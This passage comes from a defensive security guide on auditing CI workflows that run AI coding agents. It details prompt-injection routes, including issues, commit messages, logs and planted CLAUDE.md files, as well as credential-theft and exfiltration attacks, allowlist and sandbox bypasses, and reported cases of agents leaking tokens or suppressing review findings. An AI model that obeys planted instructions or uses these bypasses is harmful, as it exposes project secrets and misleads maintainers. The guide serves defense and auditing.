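- run: gh pr diff "$PR_NUMBER" > changes.diff
- run: claude -p "Review the changes in changes.diff"
```

The outsider wrote every added line in that file, and an instruction can be in a code comment, an error message, test data or documentation. The maintainers can't remove this route without giving up the review, so the job's safety has to depend on its tools, its credentials and how it uses the model's answer.

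Some workflows download the outsider's whole branch instead. The agent can then open any file in it, including files the prompt doesn't mention and instruction files the agent loads automatically. Trail of Bits looks in particular for `pull_request_target` workflows that check out the pull request's code, because those runs can have access to secrets.

Commit messages reach the model in jobs that write release notes or summarize recent work:

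```yaml
prompt: |
  Write a release note for this change:
  ${{ github.event.head_commit.message }}
```

Commit messages can carry an outsider's text into the prompt, even though the jobs that use them often run on `push`, which only people with write access can trigger. When a maintainer merges an outsider's pull request, the outsider's commit messages can become part of the project's history. The merge then starts the job, which includes those messages in the prompt. The maintainer may have reviewed the code carefully but only skimmed the messages.

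Branch names are a narrower route:

```yaml
prompt: |
  Summarize the pull request from this branch:
  ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.ref }}
```

The outsider chooses the name of the branch in their fork. Git doesn't allow spaces in it, but a model can easily read words joined by hyphens. A branch name has less room than an issue body for a plausible story, which probably makes an attack harder. Wang and colleagues group branch names with commit messages, so their 18 cases don't show how often the branch name alone was the source.

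### Build logs

When a test fails, a workflow may ask a model to explain the failure or repair the code:

```yaml
- run: npm test > test.log 2>&1 || true
- run: claude -p "Explain the failures in test.log"
```

Much of the log's wording comes from the code under test, even though the log looks like the output of the project's own machine. A test can print any text its author likes. Isbarov and colleagues used test output to deliver their instruction to move a release tag, in the attack that worked only from the owner's account. Compilers also repeat file names and lines of source code in their warnings, so an outsider may get text into the log even if their code never runs.

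People apply the same mistaken fix to logs as to issue fields. The developer dlemstra asked GitHub's Copilot how to repair a workflow that pasted log output into a script, and Copilot moved the log into an environment variable. That was sensible because the script only posted the log as a comment. If the next step had passed the log to a model, the change would have done nothing to prevent prompt injection.

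Trail of Bits puts the inputs of manually started workflows in the same category as logs. A maintainer starting such a workflow may paste an error report from a stranger's issue into the input box. The workflow file shows only an input that a trusted person fills in, so the auditor has to ask the maintainers what they usually put there.

### Text that the agent fetches

An agent with tools can collect text after it has started:

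```yaml
prompt: |
  Read issue ${{ github.event.issue.number }} with gh issue view,
  then choose a label for it.
```

GitHub inserts only the issue number here, but the agent then reads the stranger's title and body. Depending on the command, it may also read every comment on the issue. It could follow a link to another issue, or to a web page if its tools allow that.

Trail of Bits tells its auditor to search the prompt for `gh issue view`, `gh pr view` and `gh api`. This search catches the example above but would miss a prompt such as "look at the newest bug reports", which leaves the choice of command to the agent. The auditor therefore also needs a list of the agent's tools, and should assume that the agent will read whatever those tools can reach.

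A setting can give even a plain model call this ability. Daelman points to `enable-github-mcp` in GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which lets the model use GitHub through a server. A job with this setting enabled belongs with the agents, even if the auditor first listed it as a plain call.

### Does it help to pass only the issue number?

The last YAML fragment is close to what Wang and colleagues recommend. They advise maintainers of public triage workflows to pass a stable identifier, such as the issue number, instead of inserting the title and body into the prompt. The agent then retrieves the text through constrained commands such as `gh issue view`. Trail of Bits lists the same command as a sign of an injection route. Daelman writes that when outsiders can trigger Claude's action, an attacker can almost always leak a privileged token, even if Claude gathers the text with its own tools.

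The recommendation does have some benefits. When a workflow pastes an issue into the prompt, the stranger who wrote it can imitate the layout of the maintainers' request, close the quotation marks around the issue, and continue as if the maintainers were still writing. If the agent fetches the issue instead, the text arrives separately as the result of a command, so the model at least has a signal about where it came from. However, Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that models often give more weight to how a text sounds than to how it is tagged. The issue number is also safe to use in later shell steps, and a properly constrained command could limit the agent to one issue, without its comments.

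The stranger's words still reach the model, though, and nothing forces the model to treat them as data. Elsewhere in the same paper, Wang and colleagues apply a stricter standard by refusing to count a warning in the prompt as a protection, because it does not enforce a boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. Fetching the text doesn't enforce that boundary either. In Google's scheduled triage example, which they reported as vulnerable, a script fetched the issues with `gh issue list` and then added them to the prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend having the agent fetch the text instead, but the example still shows that retrieving text with a command does not make it safer.

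The change also has drawbacks. The agent needs a tool and usually a token to fetch the issue, while a plain model call needs neither. The agent may also fetch a version that the issue's author edited after a maintainer approved it. The change can also make the problem harder to find, because Wang and colleagues' program treats the title and body as outside text but not the number. A maintainer who follows their advice could therefore clear the warning while the model still reads the same issue.

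Neither Wang and colleagues nor Daelman compared the two designs, so the size of the benefits is still an open question. Daelman writes "almost always" but doesn't report the number of attempts. A useful test would give the same model the same hostile issues and the same tools, once with the issue text in the prompt and once with only the issue number.

Until someone runs that test, the auditor should record a fetched issue as outside text, just like a pasted one, and credit only limits that the tools enforce. If a job already has an agent with tools, passing the issue number is a reasonable small improvement. If the job only has to choose a label, it is safer to put the issue in the prompt of a model call with no tools and have a script accept only labels from a fixed list.

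## Will the model refuse instructions planted by an outsider?

Recent models often refuse instructions in an issue or a pull request description. They refuse much less reliably when the same instructions are in a file that the agent treats as guidance from the project's owner, and an outsider can supply such a file in a pull request. A model's resistance makes an attack less likely to succeed, but an auditor should not treat it as equivalent to withholding a permission from the job.

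### How GitInject tests a workflow

Much of the evidence comes from GitInject, a framework that Isbarov and colleagues built to attack real workflows. For each run, GitInject creates a new public repository and adds the workflow file, some source code and the secrets the job needs. It opens a pull request or issue containing the attacker's text, waits for the run to end, records the outcome and deletes the repository. Because the workflow runs on GitHub, the agent is subject to GitHub's real credential and permission rules, which the simulators in the researchers' comparison mostly leave out.

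The researchers wrote eleven named attacks and tried them on five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack suits every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, and in 15 of these the attack worked on at least one model. They ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub it worked either all five times or not at all.

Most of the attacks leave a trace that a program can check for through GitHub's interface, such as a token in a public comment. An attack on a reviewer's judgement leaves no such trace, because it succeeds when the review fails to mention a flaw. So Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded those reviews against a written rubric, and the researchers checked every verdict.

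### How a contributor's file becomes the owner's guidance

Many coding agents look in the repository for an instruction file, in which the owner explains how to build the project and what conventions to follow. Anthropic's agent reads CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's reads AGENTS.md and Google's reads GEMINI.md. The shortened workflow below asks Claude to review each pull request:

```yaml
on: pull_request
jobs:
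  review:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
        with:
          prompt: Review this pull request.
```

The prompt contains no outside text, and a search for event fields would find nothing. An outsider can still give the agent instructions:

1. The outsider adds a CLAUDE.md to their fork, or edits the existing one, and opens a pull request.
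2. The checkout step downloads the project's code merged with the outsider's changes, which puts the outsider's CLAUDE.md in the agent's working folder.
3. The client, the program that runs the model, finds the file and loads it as the owner's guidance.
4. The model begins the review with those instructions already in its context.

Google's client loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, OpenAI's searches the folders for AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's action has the model "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. All three treat the file as trusted because of its name and location, even though no maintainer has merged it.

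A reviewing model normally reads the diff, which shows that the pull request changed CLAUDE.md. Some models connect that change to the instructions the client loaded, but nothing in the client makes them do so. Isbarov and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that once the client has loaded such a file, the model cannot distinguish it from one the owner wrote.

Vendors also keep adding new kinds of instruction file. Google's client loads custom commands from TOML files in the repository, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these as attack routes. An auditor should check which files the installed version of the agent loads and whether each comes from the project's branch or the contributor's.

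### Why `pull_request` does not close this route

Running a workflow on `pull_request` instead of `pull_request_target` doesn't keep out an outsider's instruction file. People usually recommend `pull_request` so that an outsider's code never runs with the project's secrets. But its checkout step downloads the merged code by default, including the outsider's file, whereas under `pull_request_target` it downloads the project's own branch unless the workflow specifies the contributor's code.

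The safer `pull_request` trigger reduces what an attacker can gain. Isbarov and colleagues could steal the Gemini API key only under `pull_request_target`. A run from a fork could still leak its GITHUB_TOKEN, but that token is read-only.

An attacker can mislead the AI reviewer without access to any secrets. The run's read-only token can't post a comment, so the misleading review would appear in the run's log or as a passed check, unless a later workflow posts it. But a fork's run often lacks the model's API key, so projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions have a reason to switch to `pull_request_target` and check out the contributor's code. This puts the planted file in a run that has access to the project's secrets.

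### How an instruction file hid a security flaw

In one GitInject attack, the pull request adds a module that protects a website against forged requests. The module uses Python's `==` operator to compare the visitor's secret token with the expected one. That comparison can stop at the first character that differs, so a guess that starts correctly may take slightly longer to reject than one that doesn't. An attacker who measures many responses may be able to work out the token one character at a time. Programmers avoid this timing flaw with a function such as `hmac.compare_digest`, whose running time doesn't depend on where the difference is.

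The same pull request adds a CLAUDE.md with a section on review scope. That section includes an instruction not to comment on comparison operators in security code, on the grounds that a separate security team reviews that code. Claude's review described the token comparison as appropriate and raised only points unrelated to security. In a run without the CLAUDE.md, Claude flagged the flaw.

A maintainer would have trouble noticing this attack, because the agent runs no strange command and the instruction resembles a policy that a large company might have. Removing the agent's tools doesn't help, because the harm comes from what the review omits.

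The researchers also tried to influence reviewers by putting a made-up notice about an internal audit in the pull request description. This worked on `gpt-4o-mini` and the two Gemini Flash models, and failed on the other six.

### Results for nine models

The table shows how many attacks worked on each model, excluding the Cline workflow and the attack that runs up the project's model bill. That attack worked on every model the researchers tried it on, including `claude-opus-4-7`, probably because a request for a very long answer looks like ordinary work.

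| Model | Attacks in a pull request or issue body | Attacks in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| `claude-haiku-4-5` | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| `claude-opus-4-7` | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| `gpt-4o-mini` | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| `gpt-5` | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| `gpt-5.4` | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| `gemini-2.5-flash` | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| `gemini-3-flash` | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
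| `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in a pull request or issue body. Seven followed both instruction files, and the other two, `claude-opus-4-7` and `gpt-5.4`, resisted every attack in the table.

To separate the effect of the file from the effect of the request, the researchers put the same request in the instruction file in some runs and in the pull request description in others. Across the seven models that followed instruction files, the request worked only in the file in ten of 14 comparisons, and in both places in the other four. For example, on all three Gemini models, the request for the Gemini API key succeeded in every run when it was in GEMINI.md and failed in every run when it was in the description.

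The two models that resisted were the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI in the test. But `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed the instructions in both files, so an auditor can't assume that upgrading the model will fix the problem.

### How much five runs can show

Such uniform results are unusual for language models, so the researchers checked whether they depended on the exact wording. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, for both delivery routes, and the researchers ran each paraphrase once on `claude-sonnet-4-5`. For both attacks, all ten paraphrases worked in CLAUDE.md and all ten failed in the pull request description. The difference between the routes therefore didn't depend on the exact wording, at least for one model in one workflow. The pull request description may still be unsafe, because a determined attacker would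 try a different approach instead of rewording one that fails.

Five runs are also too few to establish a low success rate. When an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown rate, is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

An attack that failed in all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 43% (3.84 / 8.84). By the same method, an attack that worked in all five could have a true rate as low as 57%. To bring the upper limit below 5%, a tester would need 73 failures in a row, and to bring it below 1%, about 380. Even then, the result would apply only to the attack, model and workflow tested.

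The researchers reported the attacks to the vendors before publishing, so some of the results may be out of date. An auditor who wants to rely on a particular result should repeat the test on the current version.

### GitLab and Hugging Face

Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. One attack steals a token and the other hides the timing flaw. Both worked in five out of five runs on each platform when the instructions were in CLAUDE.md.

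When the instructions were in the pull request description, both attacks failed in every run on GitHub and GitLab. On Hugging Face, the token theft worked five times out of five and the timing-flaw attack worked once. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the description from the owner's guidance, but they didn't examine its internals. A model that resists these attacks on one platform may therefore not resist them on another.

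### Two targets that refused a real attacker

In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) describes a real campaign that included an attack that used a planted instruction file. Between February 21 and March 2, 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked workflows in at least seven public repositories. The account's profile described it as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma is a co-founder of StepSecurity, which sells protection for GitHub Actions.

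One of the targets, `ambient-code/platform`, used Claude Code to review pull requests. Its workflow ran on `pull_request_target`, let any GitHub user trigger it, checked out the contributor's code, and gave the job permission to change the repository's contents. The bot opened a pull request that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to edit the README, push the change and post a comment approving the pull request. It then opened a second pull request with instructions presented as the project's review guidelines.

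Claude Code, running on `claude-sonnet-4-6`, refused both times and warned the maintainers in its review. In the reasoning included in the second run's summary, the model identified the CLAUDE.md in its context as the new version from the pull request. Isbarov and colleagues say a model cannot make this connection.

Sharma also credits the workflow's tool restrictions. The agent could run only four `gh` commands, so it could not have edited the README or pushed a change. But one of those commands posts comments on pull requests, so only the model's refusal prevented the false approval.

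In GitInject, by contrast, `claude-sonnet-4-5` followed the planted files in every run. The newer model may be more resistant, but the attacks were also different. The bot's instructions were to vandalize a README, which is much easier to recognize as hostile than a request to leave certain findings to another team. Two refusals are also weak evidence of a low success rate, because by the formula above they are consistent with a rate of up to 66%.

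The same bot attacked the monitoring company Datadog, where Claude assigns new issues to teams. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes two hostile issues. One contained instructions to label every open issue, and the other to change the file that lists the project's code owners. The model ignored both and did its normal work. The issues referred to specific warnings in the job's prompt, which suggests that the attacker had read it. Anyone can read the workflow file in a public repository, so an attacker can tailor an issue to the defensive wording in it.

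The bot ran commands in another Datadog repository through ordinary script injection. Hamsen and colleagues advise maintainers to treat modern models as vulnerable, even though their own model had resisted.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that measured resistance on a much larger scale, with 464 people making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attacks were indirect, meaning the hostile text was in material the agent read during its task, as it would be in a workflow. In the coding scenarios, contestants planted text in places such as code comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions.

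Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, 2.5% of attempts succeeded in coding scenarios and 4.8% in scenarios with other tools. But with repeated attempts, contestants still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace.

The researchers call these rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. An attacker can get some of the same information from a public repository, since the workflow file often contains the prompt and the list of tools.

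The rates may be too low for theft, because in most scenarios an attempt counted only if the agent also hid the action from its user. Someone who steals a token from a public comment doesn't need the agent to hide anything, as long as they can use the token before it expires. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of cases, more often than they both carried it out and concealed it.

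An attacker can also try many times. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. A maintainer might notice 100 hostile issues in one project, but an attacker who doesn't care which project they compromise can post one issue in each of 100 projects.

Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. When the researchers reran the 44 attacks in their benchmark that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, 44% to 81% worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

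### What the model makers report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish results of injection tests in system cards, the safety reports for their models. The results depend heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that all 200 attack attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first attempt. Within 200 attempts, 78.6% worked without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Hamsen and colleagues quote another figure from this card, a 21.7% chance of success within 100 attempts.

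Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that read the Fable 5 card, puts the success rate of adaptive attacks on coding tasks at 0.41% for Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the text after each failure. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a test by the security company Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but that result is weak evidence of how it would perform in a job that reads pull requests.

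An auditor has to check which kind of attack a published failure rate covers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive through files, repositories and tool results. Instructions planted in a stranger's issue or pull request are an indirect attack, so the higher figure is the relevant one. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the lower figure partly measures how well the model resists an attacker it was trained against.

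Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratories. Willison (2026) describes a test in which 6,000 emailed attempts failed to extract a secret from an Opus 4.6 agent whose prompt contained explicit rules against injection. By contrast, OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Mozilla's 0DIN researchers used prompts hidden in a clean-looking repository to get Claude Code to run malicious commands.

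Both companies have since released newer models. An auditor can start by looking for results on indirect attacks against coding agents in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A rate measured with hostile text in a file or tool result may not hold for a planted CLAUDE.md, which the client presents as the owner's guidance.

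### What an auditor can credit to the model

The auditor should first work out what would happen if the model obeyed the outsider completely. If the worst result is a wrong label, the model's resistance hardly matters. If the agent could publish a credential or change a release, even a 0.5% success rate is too high, because attackers can easily try again. Microsoft (2026), whose researchers saw injection attempts in public repositories, advises treating a workflow that processes untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has secrets, tools for reading files, or a way to communicate externally.

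After that, the auditor can use the model's record to help decide which problems to fix first. A job whose model has done well against indirect attacks on coding agents is less urgent than the same job with a weak model. Hamsen and colleagues note that attackers had a 58.4% chance of beating Claude Haiku 4.5 within ten attempts, so switching a triage job to a small model to save money can make it much easier to attack. The auditor should record the exact model name, because if the workflow uses the action's default model, an update to the action can change the model without any edit to the workflow file.

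When the client loads instruction files from a contributor's branch, the auditor should not rely on the model to refuse planted instructions. The run's log can show whether the client loaded such files. Isbarov and colleagues confirmed from Gemini's debug log that the client had loaded the planted file before the review began, and the log of the `ambient-code` run shows the checkout of the attacker's fork.

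If the log is unclear, the auditor can use an account with no access to the project to open a pull request that adds an instruction file with a harmless request, such as ending the review with a particular word. If the word appears, the route is open. If it doesn't, the client may still have loaded the file without the model following it, so the auditor has to check the client's documentation or code before ruling the route out.

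## What can the agent do with its tools?

An agent that follows an outsider's instructions can still do only what its tools and runner allow. The auditor therefore lists each agent's tools and works out what an outsider could do with them. The workflow file often doesn't show all of this, because one permitted command can run others and the action may publish the agent's answer automatically.

### Where each action grants tools

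The table combines the fields that Trail of Bits has its auditor read with settings from the vendors' own documentation.

| Action | Where to read the grant | Values that remove most limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | `claude_args`, which can contain `--allowedTools` and `--disallowedTools`; `settings` | `Bash(*)` |
| Gemini CLI Action | `settings`, which can contain `tools.core` (`coreTools` in older files) and `sandbox` | `run_shell_command` with no command named; `--yolo` in older versions |
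| Codex Action | `sandbox` or `permission-profile`; `safety-strategy`; `codex-args` | `danger-full-access`; `unsafe` |
| GitHub AI Inference | `enable-github-mcp` | `true` |

A grant for Claude might look like this:

```yaml
- uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
  with:
    prompt: Summarize issue ${{ github.event.issue.number }}.
    claude_args: --allowedTools "Read,Bash(gh issue view:*)"
```

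The `Read` entry lets Claude open files, and the `Bash` entry lets it run shell commands that begin with `gh issue view`. A settings file can add rules that allow a tool, deny it, or require a person's approval. Anthropic warned in its October 2025 documentation that rules for shell commands check only the beginning of the command and that an agent can get around them. If a workflow has no tool list, the agent still has default tools, so the auditor has to look them up for the installed version.

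Gemini's `tools.core` is also a list of permitted command prefixes. A matching list forbids commands, but Google warns that it relies on simple string matching and is "not a security mechanism", so an auditor should not count it as a protection. The workflow file may not contain all of the agent's permissions. Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* describes settings files at the system, user and project levels. Newer versions of the CLI also read the rules described in Google's *Policy engine*, which can allow a command, deny it or ask the user. Nobody can answer in CI, so the auditor should check how the client handles an "ask" rule.

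The `sandbox` setting limits which files Codex can change and whether it can use the network. A separate setting, `safety-strategy`, controls Codex's privileges on the runner. According to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the default is `drop-sudo`, which removes `sudo`, the command that gives a program administrator rights, before Codex starts. The OpenAI key passes through a helper program on the same machine, and a program with administrator rights could read the key from the helper's memory.

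The `read-only` strategy protects the key less well than `drop-sudo`, although it sounds stricter. It stops Codex from changing files or using the network directly, but leaves it with elevated privileges. OpenAI's *codex-action* notes that Codex could then read the key if it can reach the helper's memory. Windows runners support only `unsafe`, which removes no privileges. Newer versions of the action have a beta `permission-profile` input that replaces `sandbox`. A workflow that sets both inputs fails before Codex starts.

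Daelman writes that Codex is vulnerable only if the maintainers have misconfigured both `allow-users` and `safety-strategy`. This holds at most for theft of the key, because removing `sudo` does not stop a planted instruction file from distorting a review.

In GitHub's `ai-inference` action, the `enable-github-mcp` setting gives the model tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Daelman warns that an attacker whose injection succeeds can then use those tools with a privileged GitHub token. The workflow file may not list the individual tools, so the auditor has to judge what the agent can do from the token's permissions.

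### What each kind of tool allows

The next table runs roughly from the least to the most dangerous tool.

| Tool | What an outsider could do through it |
|---|---|
| Reading files | Find secrets on the runner, if the agent also has some way to publish them |
| Writing to issues and pull requests | Publish secrets, post a false approval, or relabel and rewrite issues |
| Editing code | Change what the job commits, or change a script that a later step runs |
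| Fetching web pages | Bring in more instructions, and send data out in the address of the page |
| Unrestricted shell | All of the above, using any credential the shell can reach |

The order is only a guide, because tools are more dangerous in combination. An agent that can read files and write comments can steal a secret, which it couldn't do with either tool alone. An agent that can edit code but not commit it can still do harm if a later step in the same job runs the edited file with more privileges. OpenAI advises maintainers to make Codex the last step in its job for a similar reason.

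A file-reading tool that isn't confined to the project's folder can also read secrets that nobody saved to disk. Jobs usually pass secrets in environment variables, and Linux presents the environment variables of running programs as files.

### Why a short list can still be broad

Most of the trouble with short lists comes from the shell. Take a harmless command that begins with `echo`, which prints text:

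```shell
echo "Report written on $(date)"
```

The shell runs `date` first, inserts its output into the sentence, and then runs `echo`. A rule that checks only the beginning of the line allows this because `echo` is permitted, even though two commands run. An outsider can request a harmful command in place of `date`, so Trail of Bits tells auditors to reject the argument that a tool list makes a workflow safe.

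Variables work the same way. In the PromptPwnd attack, Gemini ran a command that contained only the names of two variables, and the shell replaced the names with the secrets.

Whether such a trick works depends on how the client checks commands. Docker's coding agent, for example, examines the entire line before it approves anything. It never treats a command as safe if it contains another command, chains several together, or uses an option that makes a harmless-looking program write files or start a helper program. An auditor who finds a plain list of command prefixes should assume that the check is weaker than Docker's unless the client's documentation shows otherwise.

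Some programs normally run other people's code. Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* gives examples in which permitting `npm`, the JavaScript package manager, also permits `npm install`. Packages can contain scripts that run during installation, and if the job has checked out a pull request, an outsider may have chosen the packages. `npm test` runs the test command in the project's configuration file, which the pull request can change. Build tools and test runners in other languages also run code that a pull request can change.

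An agent can leak secrets through a comment tool without any trick, because the tool is meant to post text that anyone can read. Exposure depends only on whether the agent can obtain a secret.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan showed how attackers could steal credentials from three vendors' agents without an outside server. *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University worked with Guan on the last two. The title is a play on "command and control", the server from which an attacker normally directs compromised machines, because the attackers used GitHub for this instead.

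Claude Code Security Review, a separate action from the general-purpose Claude Code Action, inserted the pull request's title into its prompt and started Claude with no list of permitted or forbidden tools. Claude also inherited all the job's environment variables. Guan used the title to ask Claude to list the running programs with their environment variables and report the result as a security finding. Claude ran a command to get the list, and the action posted the finding as a comment on the pull request. The comment contained the Anthropic key and the job's GitHub token.

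Claude didn't need a comment tool to publish the credentials, because the action publishes whatever Claude returns. The credentials also appeared in the run's log, where an attacker could collect them without leaving anything in the pull request's conversation. An auditor should therefore count the action's published output and a public repository's logs among the ways credentials can leak.

Against Gemini, the researchers used an issue's title and its comments. Gemini posted its API key as a public comment on the issue.

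GitHub's Copilot agent was better protected. It takes on an issue assigned to it and opens a pull request with the result. Guan hid instructions in an HTML comment, so that the maintainer who assigned the issue would see only an ordinary request. Three protections then stood between the agent and a theft, and each failed for a different reason:

- GitHub removed secrets from the environment of the shell that Copilot used. The program that started the shell, and an MCP server beside it, still had them, and the shell could inspect both.
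- GitHub scanned the changes for secrets before Copilot could push them. The scanner looked for the usual beginnings of GitHub tokens, and a simple re-encoding of the text removed those.
- A firewall blocked connections to unapproved sites. Copilot has to reach GitHub to do its work, so GitHub was on the approved list, and the secrets left in a commit.

Guan recovered four credentials from the file in the resulting pull request. A stricter firewall would not have stopped any of the three attacks unless it had blocked GitHub, which would also have prevented the agents from posting a review or opening a pull request. Blocking other sites is still worth doing because it prevents the easier attack of sending a secret straight to the attacker's server.

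The attacks differ in what they required from the project. Guan acknowledges that an outsider can carry out the attack on the Claude reviewer only if the project gives secrets to pull requests from forks. The Copilot attack required a maintainer to assign the issue. The Gemini attack required neither, so it was the most direct of the three for an outsider.

Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and responded by blocking the command that lists running programs. Guan points out that the agent can get the same information by reading system files. Anthropic also stated that the action is "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and added security advice to its documentation. GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue, then reopened it and called the exposure an architectural limitation that it was working to restrict. Guan recommends listing the tools,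 secrets and network access the agent may use, instead of trying to list everything it may not.

### When the sandbox starts too late

A sandbox confines a program so that it can't reach the rest of the machine, whatever commands it runs. It can contain harmful commands that a command list fails to block, but it protects the runner only from what happens inside it. Gemini CLI had a flaw in what it did before the sandbox started.

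Until version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project's folder when it ran in CI, and it loaded environment variables from a file in that folder. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-12537, places the flaw in the code that launches the sandbox container. A crafted file could make that code run the attacker's commands directly on the runner, before the sandbox existed.

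The outsider needed a workflow that put their files in the project's folder, such as a review workflow that checks out the contributor's branch. They didn't have to persuade the model of anything, so its resistance to prompt injection offered no protection. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation when the record appeared in June 2026.

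A second flaw, fixed in the same release, concerned the tool list. In `--yolo` mode, Gemini CLI approves every tool call without asking, which is convenient in CI. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of Google's advisory in a public vulnerability database, this mode ignored the fine-grained entries in the user's tool list, so a list that permitted only `echo` in fact permitted any command. An auditor who read such a workflow in March 2026 would have wrongly concluded that the agent could run only `echo`.

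Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1 of the client and 0.1.22 of the action. The action normally installs the latest client, but a workflow that sets `gemini_cli_version` may still be running an old one, so the auditor should check the version in a recent run's log. After the update, some workflows can fail silently because the client now enforces the allowlist. A maintainer in a hurry might fix them by allowing far more than the task needs.

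Maintainers can also turn the automatic trust back on. Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* advises projects that handle untrusted data to restrict the agent's tools first and then set a variable that marks the folder as trusted. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, an untrusted folder can't supply settings, environment files, custom commands or connections to MCP servers. Setting the variable makes the client accept all of these again. If the folder contains a contributor's branch, the contributor may supply them, even if the maintainers wrote their own tool list carefully.

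The auditor should search for `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`, for the shorter spelling `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` that appears in the advisory, and for the option `--skip-trust`. Wherever one of them appears, the auditor should find out whose files are in the folder. The auditor should also confirm that a sandbox is in use. Google added `sandbox: false` to a tools configuration in one change to the action's repository, so a project that copied its settings from an example may not have a sandbox.

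Elad Meged, who helped report the sandbox flaw, is a researcher at the security company Novee, which presented its work on coding agents at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee found critical flaws in the vendors' own repositories, running their default configurations, so a project can't treat a vendor's example as evidence that its own workflow is safe.

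### When an approved site carries the data out

Claude Code had a comparable weakness in its network rules. Its WebFetch tool, which retrieves web pages, came with some sites approved in advance, such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish models and files. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the approval covered every address on the site, including pages an attacker controlled, and that `--allowedTools` did not restrict it. A workflow could therefore still fetch these pages even if its tool list left out WebFetch.

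Hugging Face counts downloads of each file. An attacker could steer the agent to download particular files from the attacker's own repository, encoding a secret in the pattern of downloads, and then read the secret from the counts. The attacker didn't have to compromise the site or make the agent post anything, but first had to get the model to read and follow their text. The flaw has a medium severity score of 6.0, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163.

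Earlier flaws in Claude Code's approvals had similar effects. In August 2025, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) recorded that the built-in list of safe commands was so broad that Claude Code could read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation. In February 2026, OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) reported that Claude Code checked only the beginning of an address when deciding whether to trust it. An attacker could pass this check by registering a domain that begins with the name of a trusted one.

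Updating the client closes these particular holes, but approving a site like Hugging Face or GitHub is still risky because strangers can publish there and sometimes see traces of what others have read. For each approved site, the auditor should ask whether an outsider could receive anything there. An outsider usually can on a package registry or a file-sharing service. A vendor's model API gives outsiders less opportunity, though the agent's key may still be worth stealing.

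### Finding the smallest set of tools

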